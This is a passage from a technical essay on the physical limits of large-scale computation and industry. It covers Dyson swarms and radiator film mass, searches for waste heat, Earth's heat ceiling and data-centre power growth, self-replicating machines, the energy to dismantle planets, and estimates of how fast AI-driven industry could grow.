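| 5.7 × 10²³ W | all the light of a small red dwarf star | 1.2 × 10²⁴ kg | 0.2 of the Earth |
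| 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | all the light of the Sun | 8 × 10²⁶ kg | 0.4 of Jupiter |

The first three cases appear to need little enough material that small icy bodies already in the right region could supply it. Even at 100 grams per square metre, the halo in the second row would need only a few times the mass of Ceres. The last comparison overstates the usable material, because Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, which make poor film.

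The calculation shows that cold panels are possible, but not that they are the best choice when a swarm captures only part of the Sun's light. A swarm that catches a ten-thousandth of the light gains nothing by using it sparingly, because the rest escapes anyway. If the same film were moved close enough to the Sun to run at 120 kelvins, it could catch all the light. Each erasure would take ten times as much energy, but the swarm could carry out about 1,000 times as many every second. Saving energy becomes worthwhile when the panels already catch nearly all the light, or when the energy comes from a store such as fusion fuel. Hardware that works only when cold would be another reason to keep the panels far from the Sun.

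Garrett's better argument concerns small stars. The mass of film depends on the power it has to shed, and the red dwarf in the table has only 0.15 percent of the Sun's output but shines for about 10¹² years instead of 10¹⁰. Over its lifetime it supplies about 15 percent as much energy as the Sun, and a civilisation with plenty of time could use all of that with a swarm that needs 0.15 percent as much film at the same temperature.

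### Where the solar system's matter runs out

Garrett's formula also gives the point at which the Sun's planets would no longer provide enough film. The next table assumes that the panels catch all the Sun's light and uses Wright's formula for the number of erasures.

| Panel temperature | Mass at 5 g/m² | Mass at 100 g/m² | Erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ kg | 3.4 × 10²⁰ kg | 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ |
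| 300 K | 2.1 × 10²¹ kg | 4.1 × 10²² kg | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 100 K | 1.7 × 10²³ kg | 3.4 × 10²⁴ kg | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 30 K | 2.1 × 10²⁵ kg | 4.1 × 10²⁶ kg | 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 12 K | 8.1 × 10²⁶ kg | 1.6 × 10²⁸ kg | 4.4 × 10⁴⁸ |

At 300 kelvins and 5 grams per square metre, the film would weigh little more than twice as much as Ceres. At 12 kelvins it would need nearly five times the 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of heavier elements that Sandberg estimates for the solar system outside the Sun. Using all of that matter as film would cool the panels to about 18 kelvins. The swarm would then have about 80,000 times the mass it has at 300 kelvins and perform about 18 times as many erasures.

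Heavier panels use up the available matter sooner. At 100 grams per square metre, the swarm at 300 kelvins would have a little over half the mass of the Moon, and using all the solid matter would cool the panels only to about 37 kelvins. The colder swarm would have about 4,100 times the mass and perform 8 times as many erasures.

Sunlight would push much lighter panels away. Garrett calculates that film lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre could not stay in orbit around the Sun at any distance. Even film at that limit, made from all the solid matter, would cool only to about 11 kelvins. These temperatures are slightly too low for panels that completely surround a star, because such panels cannot lose heat inwards. A closed shell would need twice as much film to stay equally cool, so with the same amount of film it would reach 21 kelvins instead of 18.

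In 1999 Sandberg calculated an ideal temperature of 6 kelvins, for a shell 4,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. He assumed that the machine's engines would run on the temperature difference between the shell and the background of space, which shrinks as the shell gets colder. Wright instead has the engines run on the difference between the starlight and the shell, so colder is always better and only the supply of matter sets a limit. Sandberg called his shell far too large to be practical. Even if it were made of film weighing 5 grams per square metre, it would have the mass of 15 Jupiters. His estimate of its capacity, 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ erasures a second, is about 35 times higher than his own formula gives.

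Colder panels also take longer to communicate, because they have to be farther from the Sun. Panels at 12 kelvins would be about 550 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and a signal would take more than six days to cross the swarm.

### Adding the computers

All these masses are for panels alone. The solar system has about 0.45 kilograms of solid matter for each watt of sunlight, so matter would run out before light if the hardware used less than about 2.2 watts per kilogram, and light would run out first if it used more.

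A brain uses about 14 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the Sun's whole output would power 2.7 × 10²⁵ kilograms of hardware, about a sixth of the solid matter around the Sun, so energy would run out first. The hardware would weigh 13,000 times as much as the film needed to cool it at 300 kelvins, so counting only the panels can badly underestimate the mass of a warm swarm.

It also changes what cooling can achieve. Suppose this hardware worked at the Landauer limit, but a kilogram of it could erase no more bits per second when cold than at 300 kelvins. Erasing eighteen times as many bits per second would then take eighteen times the hardware, which is nearly three times the solid matter available. Cooling could therefore raise the erasure rate only about sixfold before the matter ran out.

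Very fast hardware reverses the proportions. Bradbury quotes an estimate by Drexler that molecular-scale mechanical logic would release about 10¹² watts per cubic metre. A solid block of it would be impossible to cool, but a layer averaging a billionth of a metre thick would produce as much heat as a panel at 300 kelvins can radiate. At the density of diamond, the hardware needed to use the Sun's entire output would weigh less than a thousandth as much as the film. Bradbury likewise thought the computers in his design would probably weigh very little compared with the radiators and coolant, though he said he still had to work this out.

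Reversible computers are likely to run out of matter before energy, because they save energy by running slowly. Quantum-dot circuits as dense as diamond would use about 18 watts per kilogram at full speed. On Sandberg's assumption that running at 3 percent of full speed cuts their heat by a factor of 1,000, they would use 0.018 watts per kilogram. At that speed, all the solid matter in the solar system, built into such circuits, would use less than 1 percent of the Sun's light. Storage also needs hardly any power, so a machine that mostly stores data is likely to run out of matter first too, while one that erases bits quickly is likely to run out of light first.

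### Sandberg's swarm

Sandberg's *Uranos*, an example of a machine around a star, shows how the supplies of matter and energy combine. It is a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, with collectors hundreds of kilometres across and microscopic devices that travel between them to make repairs. It uses all 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of solid matter, 1 percent of it to collect energy. It converts 30 percent of the sunlight into useful power and runs at 395 kelvins.

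Several of the results do not follow from these assumptions. Sandberg rounds the Sun's output to 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and thirty percent of that is four times the power he states. Dividing his figure for Uranos by his figure for Zeus, the cold diamond-like sphere, gives 3 × 10¹³, but the paper gives the ratio as 10²². He also seems to have scaled up the node count from Zeus's, which was a billion times too high. The table recalculates the node count in proportion to mass, and the storage from his density of 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre.

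| Quantity | Sandberg's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Power available | 3 × 10²⁵ W | 1.2 × 10²⁶ W |
| Erasures per second | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Erasures compared with Zeus | 10²² times | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ times |
| Storage | up to 10⁵² bits | 2.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits |
| Nodes | 10³⁹ | about 9 × 10²⁹ |

The corrections don't change Sandberg's main conclusion. Uranos has about 17 times the mass of Zeus but can erase about a hundred trillion times as many bits, because it has far more power and far more area for shedding heat. He suggests that the swarm do the processing while cold bodies like Zeus orbit outside it as archives.

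The recalculated rate is about a quarter of the maximum that Wright's formula allows at 395 kelvins. Most of the shortfall comes from the 30 percent efficiency. Better engines could therefore raise the rate more than extra mass could, since quadrupling the erasures through mass alone would take 256 times as much mass.

Uranos has more than enough matter for its collectors. One percent of the solid matter, spread over a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would come to 6 kilograms per square metre, over a thousand times as heavy as Garrett's film. The other 99 percent would have only about 0.7 watts per kilogram, a twentieth of what a brain uses per kilogram, so most of it would have to be storage or slow hardware.

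### What searches for waste heat have found

The infrared glow that Dyson predicted is hard to search for mainly because dust around stars glows in the infrared too. Dyson recognised this problem in 1960, and Wright agrees that an infrared glow alone would not show that anyone had built something.

Richard Carrigan carried out one of the first thorough searches for Dyson spheres, using data from the IRAS satellite. According to Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008), the satellite could detect a sphere with the Sun's output up to about 300 parsecs (1,000 light-years) away. That volume contains about a million Sun-like stars. Carrigan was left with seventeen candidates, which needed further observations to confirm or rule out.

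A more recent search, Project Hephaistos, examined five million stars using combined measurements from three later sky surveys. It also found candidates, but Garrett reports that follow-up observations suggest dusty galaxies far behind the stars contributed infrared light in many cases. No candidate from either search has been confirmed.

These results provide little evidence about the coldest or hottest designs. Garrett notes that almost all searches have looked for structures at about 100 to 600 kelvins. The haloes he proposes would be far colder. Wright argues that scarce panels belong close to the star. Those panels could be hotter than the searched range, since he expects their heat to appear at mid-infrared or shorter wavelengths, possibly even as visible light.

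A swarm at 10 kelvins can emit as much total power as one at 300 kelvins, but it must be much larger, and it shines at wavelengths of a fraction of a millimetre. Garrett calculates that the Planck satellite's catalogues should include any complete 10-kelvin shell within about 8,000 light-years that emits as much power as the Sun. Astronomers have not checked the entries for such shells, so one could already be listed as something else.

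For partial swarms, Garrett proposes re-examining surveys that looked for cold dust around several hundred nearby stars. In principle, these could reveal as little as 7 × 10¹⁹ watts of waste heat at 33 light-years, about 3.5 million times humanity's power use. Panels should be distinguishable from dust by their stronger emission at long wavelengths, and from cold gas clouds by their lack of the clouds' spectral lines. Their glow should also move across the sky with the star, unlike a background galaxy's. Garrett says that his analyses of the nearby-star surveys and the Planck catalogues are still in preparation.

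## How much power can be used on Earth before waste heat sets the limit

A machine that stayed on Earth would reach a limit on waste heat long before it ran out of fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, holds 1.6 × 10³¹ joules in the world's seawater. That would cover humanity's present energy use for 25 billion years. But nearly all of the energy would end up as heat in the air and oceans, and Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer.

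### Earth's heat balance

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, treat the whole surface of the planet as one average square metre, which gains as much heat as it loses:

(*S*/4)(1 − *A*) + *Q* = *τσT*⁴

Here *S* is the sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 1,360 watts per square metre. *A* is the share that the planet reflects, about 0.3, and *Q* is the heat that human activity adds. *T* is the surface temperature, and *τ* allows for the greenhouse effect, in which the atmosphere sends part of the surface's radiation back down. The warming from added heat follows in four steps:

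1. A sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches its sunlight, so the average square metre receives 340 watts and absorbs 238.
2. A surface at 288 kelvins, the Earth's average, radiates 390 watts per square metre. Only 238 can leave for good if the two sides are to balance, so *τ* is about 0.61.
3. With added heat, the new temperature is *T* = 288 × (1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4).
4. For small amounts of heat, this comes to about 0.3 kelvins of warming for each watt per square metre.

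Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 watts for each of the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. By the formula, this heat warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Waste heat would reach 1 watt per square metre at about 5 × 10¹⁴ watts, 25 times present use.

The formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere. Warmer air contains more water vapour, a greenhouse gas that adds to the warming. Balbi and Lingam compared their result with climate simulations of the United States and western Europe in 2100, where waste heat might reach 1.2 watts per square metre. The formula gives 0.36 kelvins of warming, while the simulations give 0.44 to 0.54. The gap could widen over centuries. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 watts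 per square metre, and climate scientists expect this to warm the surface by about 3 kelvins in the long run, two and a half times what the formula gives for the same heat.

### Which energy sources add heat

Using coal, oil, gas, uranium or deuterium adds heat to the planet because their energy would otherwise stay stored. Wind and water power mostly draw on energy that sunlight has already delivered. Solar panels also use sunlight that would arrive anyway, but they add heat if they are darker than the surface they cover.

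Suppose a solar panel reflects 10 percent of the light that falls on it and turns 20 percent into electricity. On a desert that reflects 35 percent, the panel absorbs 25 more watts of every 100 watts of sunlight than the bare ground would, so it adds 1.25 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. On a forest that reflects 12 percent, it adds only 0.1 watts. A nuclear power station adds about 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity, because roughly two-thirds of the reactor's heat escapes at the station and the electricity turns into heat later.

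Balbi and Lingam calculate the extreme case, in which perfectly black panels cover the whole planet. The panels would collect 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and the Earth would warm by about 27 kelvins because it would no longer reflect any light. More power would require mirrors or solar satellites that send extra energy down from space, which would add heat just as fuel does.

A civilisation could also offset its waste heat by blocking sunlight, with reflective particles in the air or shades in space. If it blocked all sunlight, it could release 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of its own heat, 6,000 times present power use, without warming the Earth, but plants would then need artificial light.

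### A ceiling for life and a ceiling for machines

How much power can be used on Earth depends on how much warming is acceptable. The table applies the heat-balance formula to several temperatures, assuming that all the energy comes from fuel. The effects in the first three rows come from studies that Balbi and Lingam cite.

| Warming | Likely effect | Added heat (W/m²) | Power (W) | Multiple of present use |
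|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 20 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 520 |
| 12 K | large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals | 42 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,100 |
| 42 K | oceans begin to escape into space as water vapour | 172 | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4,400 |
| 85 K | average surface at the boiling point of water | 432 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 11,000 |

A reasonable ceiling for keeping Earth habitable is therefore about 10¹⁶ watts, and even that would do great damage. With the stronger warming that climate scientists expect, warming Earth by 6 kelvins would take only about 8 watts per square metre, or 4 × 10¹⁵ watts. The last two rows are even more likely to be too high, since water vapour would trap more heat as the oceans warmed.

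Machines could tolerate much more waste heat than the habitable ceiling allows. At 600 to 1,000 kelvins, Sandberg's cautious limit for hardware, a bare Earth could radiate about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of waste heat while absorbing as much sunlight as it does today. That is several hundred to a few thousand times the habitable ceiling. The machines would first have to remove the oceans or radiate from above the atmosphere, because steam would block their heat. The habitable ceiling limits power use only if whoever controls the machines chooses to stay below it.

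At the efficiency of an H100 chip, 10¹⁶ watts would power about 10²⁸ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and more efficient chips would raise that number without adding heat.

### What limits data centres today

Present computing is far below these ceilings. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or 0.3 percent of the power humanity uses, and it adds about a ten-thousandth of a watt of heat per square metre of Earth's surface. Data centres' power use would have to grow nearly 200,000-fold to reach 10¹⁶ watts.

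However, data centres' electricity use rose 17 percent in 2025. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected that it would reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. The agency has since raised its projection to 1,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 114 gigawatts, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The new projection implies growth of nearly 16 percent a year until 2030. Sites built for AI account for about three-quarters of the expected increase.

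The IEA uses satellite images to track the construction of 93 large AI data centres. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that their combined capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years. Once complete, they could draw about 50 gigawatts, comparable to Great Britain's electricity demand.

Industrial shortages slow this growth. Planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak, and the IEA does not expect all of them to go ahead. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same IEA study, adds that getting a grid connection takes years in many regions. Transmission lines are a large part of the problem because they can take three to five times as long to build as a wind or solar farm.

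Some companies plan to avoid the wait by burning gas on site. In August 2026 they had plans for gas plants totaling about 180 gigawatts in the United States, 11 gigawatts in Canada and 4 gigawatts elsewhere. But gas turbines are scarce too, as are transformers, memory chips, skilled workers and the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory.

The limiting shortage varies from site to site. A finished building may have no grid connection, while a site with spare power may be waiting for chips. The IEA expects these bottlenecks to last for years and has lowered its projections of electricity use to account for them. Money and time can relieve all of these shortages, but the limit on waste heat depends on the planet's area and temperature.

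### When growth would reach the ceiling

If power use grows steadily at a rate *r*, the time it takes to rise from *P*₀ to *P* is

time = ln(*P*/*P*₀) / *r*.

The time until waste heat reaches the limit depends much more on the growth rate of energy use than on the exact limit, because it varies with the logarithm of the limit. Doubling the limit adds only 32 years at 2.14 percent growth a year, which Nachtrieb and Smith give as the average for world energy use since 1964. Halving the growth rate doubles the total time. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that heat from human activity would become comparable to the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. His estimate implied growth of about 5 percent a year, more than twice the rate that followed.

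The table shows how long growth would take to reach three of the temperatures above. The first three columns of dates start from the world's energy use in 2024, and the last starts from data centres' use in 2025.

| Warming | All energy, 1% a year | All energy, 2.14% | All energy, 15% | Data centres only, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 630 years | 290 years | 42 years | 81 years |
| 42 K | 840 years | 390 years | 56 years | 95 years |
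| 85 K | 930 years | 430 years | 62 years | 101 years |

Balbi and Lingam assume that energy use grows 1 to 3 percent a year and conclude that a planet could become uninhabitable in about 1,000 years or less. They count from around 1800, when fossil fuel use took off, so more than two centuries have already passed. Growth of 1 percent a year from that date would reach the 6-kelvin threshold around 2770, and growth of 3 percent would reach it around 2130. Their own figures for 1800 and 2022 show a thirtyfold rise, or an average of 1.5 percent a year, somewhat below the 2 percent they quote. If energy use grows from today's level at the more recent rate of 2.14 percent, it would reach the threshold in the early 2300s.

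They also calculate the maximum power that any civilisation confined to an Earth-like planet could use, based on the range of starlight over which such a planet can keep liquid water. Their result, roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts, cannot be right, because by their own formula that much heat would warm the Earth by only 0.2 to 0.6 kelvins. For a star like the Sun, the range is about 900 watts per square metre, which would give about 5 × 10¹⁷ watts, so they probably made a unit error of a factor of 1,000. The corrected maximum applies to a planet that starts at the cold outer edge of the habitable range. The Earth starts much warmer, so its limit is lower.

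Nachtrieb and Smith set the limit at an average surface temperature of 373 kelvins, the boiling point of water. They say that power use growing by 15 percent a year would heat the Earth to that temperature in 67 years. Their calculation leaves out the greenhouse effect, so it starts the Earth at about 255 kelvins instead of 288. This roughly doubles their estimate of how much power can be used before the limit is reached, but correcting it brings the date forward by only five years.

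The growth rate matters far more. Nachtrieb and Smith apply the recent 15 percent growth rate of data centres to all the energy humanity uses. At the measured rate of 2.14 percent, reaching the same temperature would take about 430 years. If data centres alone kept growing at 15 percent while everything else grew at its usual rate, it would take about 100 years.

That would still be alarmingly soon, but data centres would have to expand four-million-fold without their growth rate ever falling. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that higher energy prices, better chips and a shortage of training data could slow growth first. Their simulation of energy supply also leaves out their heat limit. In it, fusion reactors burn the last of the deuterium in about 2200, decades after the same growth would have boiled the oceans.

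### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that waste heat will become the main obstacle to AI's growth in the coming decades. They suggest that AI could also reduce waste heat from other activities, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships, and sketch four futures that depend on how society uses these savings. They do not give a value for the Earth's limit or a rate of growth, so readers cannot calculate from their argument when the limit would be reached.

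A sequel does give one. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, announce a countdown of 6.5 years to ecological collapse. The calculation has three steps:

1. They put the Earth 0.3 °C below the threshold of 1.5 °C of warming. Warming the upper ocean takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree, which leaves room for 1.42 × 10²³ joules.
2. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it emits, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.
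3. Dividing the first amount by the second gives 6.5 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but heat from computers barely affects the countdown. The calculation assumes no growth and holds the planet's present energy imbalance constant. Greenhouse gases cause most of that imbalance. All human energy use equals about 3 percent of it, and data centres' energy use equals less than 0.01 percent. Removing every data centre's direct heat would extend the countdown by about five hours. The carbon dioxide from their power stations matters more because it traps heat for centuries.

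If energy use kept growing at measured rates and none of the heat escaped to space, waste heat from all human energy use would reach the same limit in about 80 years, and waste heat from data centres alone would reach it in about 60. The real times would be longer because a warmer Earth radiates more heat.

Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario where AI cuts the countdown to four or five years. Even five years would require extra heat averaging ten times humanity's present energy use. Data centres' energy use would have to grow about eightfold every year, compared with 17% in 2025. The 1.5 °C threshold, which they treat as a point of irreversible collapse, is a goal that governments agreed on, and the damage from warming grows both below and above it.

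### Machines that copy themselves

Ordinary industry grows slowly enough for people to watch its heat build up. A *replicator*, a machine that builds copies of itself from surrounding matter and energy, might grow much faster. Drexler warned in 1986 that microscopic replicators could consume the living world within days, a scenario that became known as "gray goo". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how much the heat released by building copies would slow the replicators.

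Plants and animals are the most attractive target for self-replicating machines because they supply both carbon and fuel. Freitas estimates that all living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, 23 percent of it carbon. He assumes that the smallest workable replicator has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else limited their growth, the descendants of a single machine could use up all that carbon in about two hours. Wind would take a month to carry them around the world, but an attacker could avoid this delay by releasing them in many places.

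Waste heat would limit how fast self-replicating machines could consume the biosphere. Burning all living matter would release about 10²³ joules. If the replicators did this in two hours, each square metre of land would have to radiate nearly 90 kilowatts. That would take a surface temperature of about 1,100 kelvins, hot enough to burn the plants before the replicators could use them.

Freitas therefore asks how slowly the replicators would have to work to keep the Earth below a given temperature. He assumes they release 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram, Drexler's estimate for building with carbon without trying to save energy. He also considers 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would require nearly reversible chemistry that no known design can achieve. The table gives his minimum times for the last doubling, when the replicators do half of all their building.

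| Average surface temperature | At 100 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 K of warming in his model) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 K | 12 days | 17 minutes |

In the 300-kelvin case, the replicators would reach the heat limit when their mass was about 0.001 percent of that of all living things. After that, they could add mass only at a steady rate, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

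Freitas's main result is the 20 months in the first row, which he considers plenty of time to detect the replicators and respond. His own figures support a shorter time. He assumes that converting each kilogram of living matter takes 100 megajoules, or 5 × 10²³ joules in total, which is five times the energy that burning all of that matter would release. Moreover, Drexler's estimate is per kilogram of finished machine, and only 23 percent of the matter would become machines. If the whole conversion takes about 10²³ joules, the 20 months shrink to about four. Freitas also leaves out the greenhouse effect, and he estimates that including it would lengthen the times by about 40 percent, so five or six months is a better figure.

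McCluskey objects that replicators could destroy all living matter without converting all of it. They could turn a tenth of it into copies of themselves and store the rest for later. This would release about a tenth of the heat, so the destruction could go about ten times faster, taking only two or three weeks on the corrected figures. Waste heat would still limit the speed of destruction, but it would give less protection.

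Heat also limits how many such machines could run at once. Freitas expects working nanomachines to use 10⁵ to 10⁹ watts per cubic metre. If their density is 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, between 2 × 10¹⁰ and 2 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of them could run within the 10¹⁶-watt limit for keeping Earth habitable. That is at most 4 percent of the mass of living things.

Replicators that ran on sunlight would largely escape the heat limit but would be limited by energy instead. Freitas considers airborne machines that take carbon from the air. In about two days, a single machine could multiply into a cloud that blocked the Sun, using only 0.2 percent of the carbon in the atmosphere. The cloud would go from blocking 1 percent of the sunlight, which he thought instruments could detect, to blocking all of it in only 3.5 hours. The machines would then shade one another, so converting the rest of the carbon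 would take about 72 more days.

Machines that built themselves from rock would have almost unlimited material but hardly any fuel, since most rock has already reacted with oxygen. Freitas calculates that they could collect at most 6 × 10¹⁵ watts of sunlight over all the Earth's land. If building each kilogram of machine took 100 megajoules, they would match the mass of all living things in about 2.6 years, after converting roughly the top centimetre of the continents.

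## What it costs to obtain matter and energy beyond Earth

A machine that outgrows the Earth's heat limit needs matter and energy from elsewhere. Sunlight is plentiful in space, but building panels to collect it requires solid matter, and most of the solar system's solid matter is inside planets. Lifting that matter out against gravity and refining it both take energy.

### The energy needed to take a planet apart

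For a planet of uniform density with mass *M* and radius *R*, the lifting energy follows in four steps:

1. Remove the planet in thin layers, starting at the surface. When the remaining ball has radius *r*, its mass is *Mr*³/*R*³.
2. The next layer, of thickness d*r*, has a mass of 3*Mr*² d*r*/*R*³.
3. Lifting a mass far away from a ball takes *G* × (mass of the ball) × (mass lifted)/*r*, which for this layer is 3*GM*²*r*⁴ d*r*/*R*⁶.
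4. Adding up the layers from the centre to the surface gives 3*GM*²/5*R*.

Taking the Earth apart against its own gravity would require about 2.2 × 10³² joules. The Sun radiates that much in about a week, but the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take some 40 million years to supply it. Collecting enough sunlight to finish much sooner would first require collectors covering a far larger area than the Earth does.

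| Body | Energy to take it apart | Average per kilogram | Time on the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres | 7 × 10²⁵ J | 0.08 MJ | 0.2 seconds |
| Moon | 1.2 × 10²⁹ J | 1.7 MJ | 5.5 minutes |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 5.4 MJ | 80 minutes |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10³² J | 38 MJ | 1 week |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10³⁶ J | 1,100 MJ | 170 years |

These figures are slightly low because real planets are densest at the centre. Dyson's estimate for Jupiter, 10³⁷ joules, is about five times the formula's result.

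The energy needed to remove each kilogram of material from a body grows with the square of the body's radius, so small bodies require by far the least. A rocky asteroid 2 kilometres across requires only a third of a joule per kilogram, and a stone thrown gently from its surface would never come back. Garrett relies on this for his cold haloes, which would use small icy bodies that already orbit at the right distance.

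Refining matter also takes energy, and the amount doesn't depend on the size of the body it comes from. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), the thermodynamic minimum for most materials is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice their minimum. For bodies smaller than Mercury, refining the matter therefore usually takes more energy than lifting it.

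Small bodies also lose much of their advantage if the matter has to travel. Moving a kilogram from the middle of the asteroid belt to the Earth's distance from the Sun takes a total change in speed of about 11 kilometres per second. Even with perfect launchers, this requires about 30 megajoules, several times the energy needed to lift a kilogram off Mercury. Thin panels could avoid this by tilting to sail inwards on the pressure of sunlight.

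The asteroid belt has about as much mass as the film that a 300-kelvin swarm needs to catch all the Sun's light. If the swarm's computers used as much power per kilogram as a brain, building them would require material from planets as well.

### The Mercury growth loop

Nobody would need to have all the energy in advance, because the first collectors could power the mining of material for more. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked through this idea for Mercury. They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, and the title refers to how long a swarm would need to collect the energy to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Their calculation for building the swarm has five inputs:

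- Mining starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the mines as useful power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material, at 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into refining or is lost.
- Half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors, which would weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre if they enclosed the Sun at Mercury's distance.
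- Turning material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

Armstrong and Sandberg don't give a doubling time, but it follows from their inputs. Each kilogram of collector provides about 77 watts for lifting, enough to lift another kilogram in 33 hours. In a year it can lift 269 times its own mass. If the launchers lift only the usable half of the planet, which reproduces the published total closely, the yearly growth rate *g* satisfies

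*g* = 269 × exp(−5*g*).

The solution is about 1.1, so the swarm doubles roughly every eight months. Without the five-year delay, it would double in less than a day. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| None | 31 years |
| Delay of 1 year instead of 5 | 9 years |
| Delay of 10 years | 56 years |
| Delay of 50 years | 220 years |
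| One-tenth as much power for lifting | 50 years |
| First array 100 times smaller | 36 years |

The five-year delay matters most and is the least certain input. Armstrong and Sandberg describe it as conservative but do not derive it from a factory design. They cite a self-replicating space probe, designed by Freitas in 1980, that would have taken 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it collected fuel slowly. They also assume full automation, reasoning that people will eventually be able to automate any task they can perform.

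Heat is a more serious problem. The energy budget allows 81 megajoules per kilogram lifted for refining and losses, or 1.3 × 10³¹ joules for half of Mercury. Some of this energy would remain in the refined metals as chemical energy, but most would become heat. If the refining were done on Mercury over four years, the surface would have to reach about 12,000 kelvins, twice the temperature of the Sun's surface, to radiate the heat. At 1,000 kelvins, radiating the same heat would take about 100,000 years.

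Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling only as a concern about the planet's hot core. The loop could still work if factories in orbit, with large radiators, did nearly all the refining and the launchers were efficient. Launchers that turned a tenth of their energy into heat would produce about 1 megajoule of heat per kilogram of material, roughly what rock absorbs when it warms by 1,000 kelvins. The material could carry that heat away.

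Thinner collectors would help even more. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely structure is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by struts. Iron film that thick weighs 8 grams per square metre, so the film for the whole swarm would take only 0.1 percent of Mercury's mass. Even if all the refining took place on Mercury's surface, the planet could radiate away the heat in about 200 years at a surface temperature of 1,000 kelvins. Building a swarm therefore doesn't require taking a planet apart, unless its owners also want the matter for computers.

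### How fast industry could grow on Earth

The Mercury loop needs machines that can run mines and factories without people. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, ask how fast such industry could grow on Earth once AI can do the thinking. They work at the research group Forethought and describe their analysis as a rough note. It has three stages:

| Stage | Estimated speed | Likely first limit |
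|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | a single gain of about 10 times | human labour |
| Robots run factories and build more robots | doubling in about a year at first | machinery and robot parts, then power |
| Microscopic machines build most things | doubling in days or weeks | waste heat |

The tenfold gain in the first stage combines three rough guesses. AI instructions might double the productivity of workers and triple that of firms, while people who lost office jobs might double the number of manual workers. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The industrial explosion* passed on an objection from David Manheim, who thinks the first guess relies on a normal distribution of ability. If a few workers are many times better than average, AI instructions could raise output much further.

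Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories that only made more factories could double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would raise the cost, which lengthens the doubling time to about a year.

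*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from more detailed data. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumes that robots and computers replace the workers and that all output is reinvested in growth. With 2017 production methods, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months.

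The two estimates agree, but both assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, and that the economy already has the right mix of factories. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double because it has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them.

Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons why physical industry would lag behind AI. Developers have far less data on physical work than on office work, and collecting more is expensive. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but building millions of robots takes years. Robot technology also improves more slowly than AI software.

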